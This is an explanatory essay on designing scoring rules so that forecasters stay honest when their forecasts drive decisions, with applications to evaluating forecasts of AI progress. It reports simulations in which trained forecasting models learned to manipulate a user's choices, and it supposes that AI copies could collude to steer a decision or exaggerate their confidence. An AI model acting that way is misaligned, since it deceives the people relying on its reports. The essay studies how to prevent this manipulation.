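Scoring these forecasts is also difficult because we only see what happens under the chosen option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company deciding whether to invest in solar or wind energy. Suppose an expert believes that solar has a 50% chance of making a profit and wind has a 25% chance. The company will choose the option with the higher forecast and score only that forecast. These probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who pointed out the problem in 2010.

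| Expert's forecast for solar | Forecast for wind | Company's choice | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Solar | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% (honest) | Wind | 0.19 |

The expert gets a better score by talking the company out of solar, the better investment, because wind's failure is easier to predict. Nobody will check the false forecast for solar, because the company won't invest in it. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the company relies on one expert and always picks the option that looks best.

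Traders in a market can also profit by misreporting to change a decision. Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit, and traders are paid for improving the market's forecasts. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the solar forecast is never tested, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, even though it is less likely to make a profit, and the trader expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

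### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the company to give every option some chance and to divide the score by that chance:

loss = (Brier score of the forecast for the chosen option)/(probability of choosing it)

If the company picks an option one time in ten, the loss on that option's forecast is multiplied by ten when it is picked. The two effects cancel, so the expert expects the same total loss as if the company had tried every option. In the energy example, an honest expert's expected loss is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whatever the company's preferences. Reporting 20% for solar raises it to 0.53.

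They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to grade, they will neglect the others. Students have reason to work on every question if each has some chance of being graded and the score on the graded question is divided by its chance of being picked.

They also proved that markets need this randomness to give traders a strict incentive to be honest about every option. The company can make the chance of picking an inferior option as small as it likes, but not zero. If the chance is 1%, the largest possible Brier loss grows from 1 to 100, so an expert's pay could depend mostly on the rare occasions when an inferior option is picked. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way would take enormous amounts of data if the probabilities were tiny.

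Randomization is also unacceptable when an option might be disastrous. An AI lab shouldn't accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a model it believes is dangerous just to keep its forecasters honest. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts against observable proxies for each option's consequences. The scores don't depend on the decision, so the lab can always choose the best option, provided good proxies exist.

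### Giving the expert a share of the result

A company that won't randomize can give the expert an interest in its success. Suppose the expert recommends an investment and gives a probability m that it will be profitable. Let y be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and let the loss be the Brier score minus a bonus of 1 for a profit:

loss = (m − y)² − y

An honest expert who believes the chance of a profit is q expects a penalty of q(1 − q) − q = −q². This is −0.25 for solar and −0.06 for wind, so the expert now does best by recommending solar and reporting its probability honestly. If m is the reported probability, the formula is equivalent to selling the expert 2m shares for a total price of m², where each share pays 1 if the investment makes a profit.

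Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every rule that works without randomization amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. With such a rule, the company can strictly reward honesty only about the best option and its expected value. Suppose one project will certainly earn $1 million and another is equally likely to earn nothing or $2 million. If a rule paid extra for accurately describing the spread of possible earnings, the expert would have a reason to recommend projects whose earnings are easy to predict.

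When there are several experts, the company also can't let any of them profit from the project's failure, which rules out the short-selling that real markets allow. Nor can it generally pay experts according to how much their evidence changes its beliefs. Even an expert whose evidence turns out to be worthless therefore expects a positive payment, which conflicts with the aim of rewarding contribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each expert's payment in advance, according to how much the company would pay to learn that expert's evidence.

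Shares can also help when forecasters can influence the outcome. Under the Brier score alone, the head of research who thought a release had a 40% chance did best by lowering that chance to 30%. With a bonus for the release, the expected loss would be −0.09 at 30% and −0.25 at 50%, so the head of research would do better by making the release more likely. Chen and colleagues credit Shi, Conitzer and Guo with designing rules in 2009 that encourage only actions that help the decision-maker. But the bonus has to reflect everything the decision-maker cares about. A bonus for releasing a model by June, for example, might lead the head of research to skip safety tests.

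### Making forecasters compete

Putting a value on every outcome is hard when the decision could have large social consequences. Hudson's method requires only that the decision-maker can say which of two forecasts is preferable. At least two forecasters give a probability for each option, and each one's loss is

own score − average score of the others

on the option that the decision-maker chooses. These losses always add up to zero. (Metaculus's peer score has the same basic form, but its ordinary questions don't ask for a forecast for each possible decision.) Steering the company toward a more predictable investment no longer helps a forecaster, because it improves the rivals' scores just as much.

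When experts disagree, the company could take the most favorable forecast for each investment and choose the investment with the highest one. Suppose two experts both know that solar has a 50% chance of profit and wind has 25%. If both say 20% for solar, the company will choose wind and their scores will tie. But either expert could say 50% instead, which would make the company choose solar and beat the other's score by an expected 0.09. If both say 60% for wind, either could switch to 25% without changing the company's decision and beat the other's score by an expected 0.12.

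An equilibrium is a situation where no forecaster gains by changing only their own forecasts. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the company picks the option it would pick if it knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that option. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

The forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about the options the company rejects, although a rival can exploit very large errors. The company can fix this by choosing partly at random, but it needs to include only options it would be willing to take. Hudson also shows how to find the best of many options by repeatedly splitting them in half, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

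Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user favored actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting models learn from their effect on the user's choices during training. Models trained on the ordinary log score became the most accurate about the chosen actions, but their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving when that average began to fall. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results improved.

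In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. Manipulation fell faster and by more than it did when only the incentive to manipulate was removed, as long as the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model.

The theorem assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose both experts know that solar's chance is 50%, but only the first knows that wind's is 25%. The second believes it is 45%. The company averages their forecasts, which Hudson proved also works for two equally informed forecasters. If both say what they believe, the company chooses solar and they tie. If the first expert instead says 10% for solar, solar's average falls to 30%, below wind's 35%. The company then chooses wind, and the first expert beats the second by an expected 0.04. Hudson lists unequal knowledge as a problem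 for future work, though the simulations in which the models' forecasts differed showed no sign of this kind of dishonesty.

Collusion is a separate risk. Because the losses add up to zero, the experts can't all improve their scores by conspiring. But if both say 20% for solar, each still expects a score of zero, the same as if both were honest. If they have some other reason to want the company to choose wind, they can conspire without lowering their expected scores, as long as neither breaks the agreement. Two copies of the same AI system might be especially good at keeping such an agreement, since each could expect the other to reason the same way.

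### Experts with a stake in the decision

Forecasters often care about a decision for reasons unrelated to their score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall. The mayor consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

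Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%. The forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting just over 40% adds only about 0.01 to the expected Brier score, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the value of the kickback from the forecaster's pay whenever the mayor rents the hall:

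total loss = proper score + forecaster's benefit from the decision

The benefit and the charge cancel, leaving only the proper score. Boutilier proved that every compensation scheme that makes honesty the best strategy has this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the 40% threshold, as long as the forecaster trusts that the charge will match the decision.

The mayor may know the size of the kickback only roughly. If the uncertainty is at most δ and the mayor uses, for example, the midpoint of the possible range, the forecaster can gain no more than δ by lying. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by e worsens the expected score by e², so the forecaster will never exaggerate by more than √δ, which is ten percentage points if δ is 0.01. Exaggeration can change the decision only when the true probability is near the threshold, where the mayor has little to lose by choosing wrongly.

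A forecaster with a large stake in the decision, however, may prefer not to take part. Keeping them involved can require paying them as much as the decision is worth to them. The $2,000 a year that the Forecasting Research Institute pays its panelists could hardly offset a policy decision worth $100,000 to an AI company employee with shares. Boutilier recommends choosing experts who have little at stake or whose interests match the decision-maker's.

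The rain in this example doesn't depend on where the mayor holds the ceremony. If it did, the example would also have the company's problem with solar and wind. Both problems may arise for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes systems that are allowed to act on their own only if they report enough confidence. Such a system has a reason to exaggerate its confidence even if a proper rule later scores it on every task.

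### What evaluators of AI experts can do

An evaluator who compares people's forecasts of AI progress can rarely randomize an AI lab's decisions or sell shares in the results of those decisions. Simpler safeguards exist, but the papers above support them with theorems and simulations rather than tests on people who forecast AI.

Sealing forecasts until the questions resolve has the strongest theoretical support, because the ordinary proofs then apply again unless the forecaster can affect the outcome in other ways. But the public can't use a sealed forecast. An evaluator could instead seal a random half of the forecasts, without telling forecasters which, and score only those. Forecasters would then do best by predicting what happens if nobody reads the forecast. Heitzig objects that this doesn't answer the question that readers of a published forecast have. If the forecaster is influential,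 the published forecasts could be honest and still turn out wrong, because publishing them can change the outcome.

Hiding forecasters' answers from one another can help too. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that when people report at the same time without seeing the reports they will be judged against, honesty can be strictly optimal even if the decision-maker never randomizes. This result assumes that the people reporting share the same starting beliefs. Another way to limit influence is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who did this so that new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers being forecast.

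A theorem supports the use of conditional questions, but only if the forecast can affect the outcome solely through the condition. An evaluator could ask how likely a model is to reach a benchmark score by June if its developer delays training, and how likely if there is no delay. The evaluator can score only the forecast for the choice the developer makes. That is safe for outsiders who can't affect the choice, but the developer's staff would have the same incentive as the expert who talked the company out of solar.

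Outside resolution means that someone other than the developer decides what happened. The theory of proper scoring assumes this. The AI 2025 survey would have depended less on OpenAI's decisions if an independent evaluator had rated the models' risks against criteria fixed in advance. The evaluator should also announce beforehand how it will handle a question if a company stops publishing the information needed to resolve it, as happened with the survey's question on persuasion.

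Boutilier's bounds partly support disclosing stakes, such as employees' shares, bonuses and bets on related markets, because a forecaster has less room to exaggerate when the evaluator knows their interests more precisely. But the bounds apply only if the evaluator then adjusts the forecaster's pay. Disclosure alone doesn't change the incentive, although it may help readers decide how far to trust a forecast.

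No theorem supports reporting insiders' scores separately, but doing so helps readers avoid mistaking access to a company's plans, or power over them, for foresight. The evaluator should decide who counts as an insider question by question, since someone at Anthropic is an insider on the company's next training run but not on a competitor's benchmark score. The evaluator could then report that person's insider forecasts in a separate table and include the rest in the ordinary rankings.
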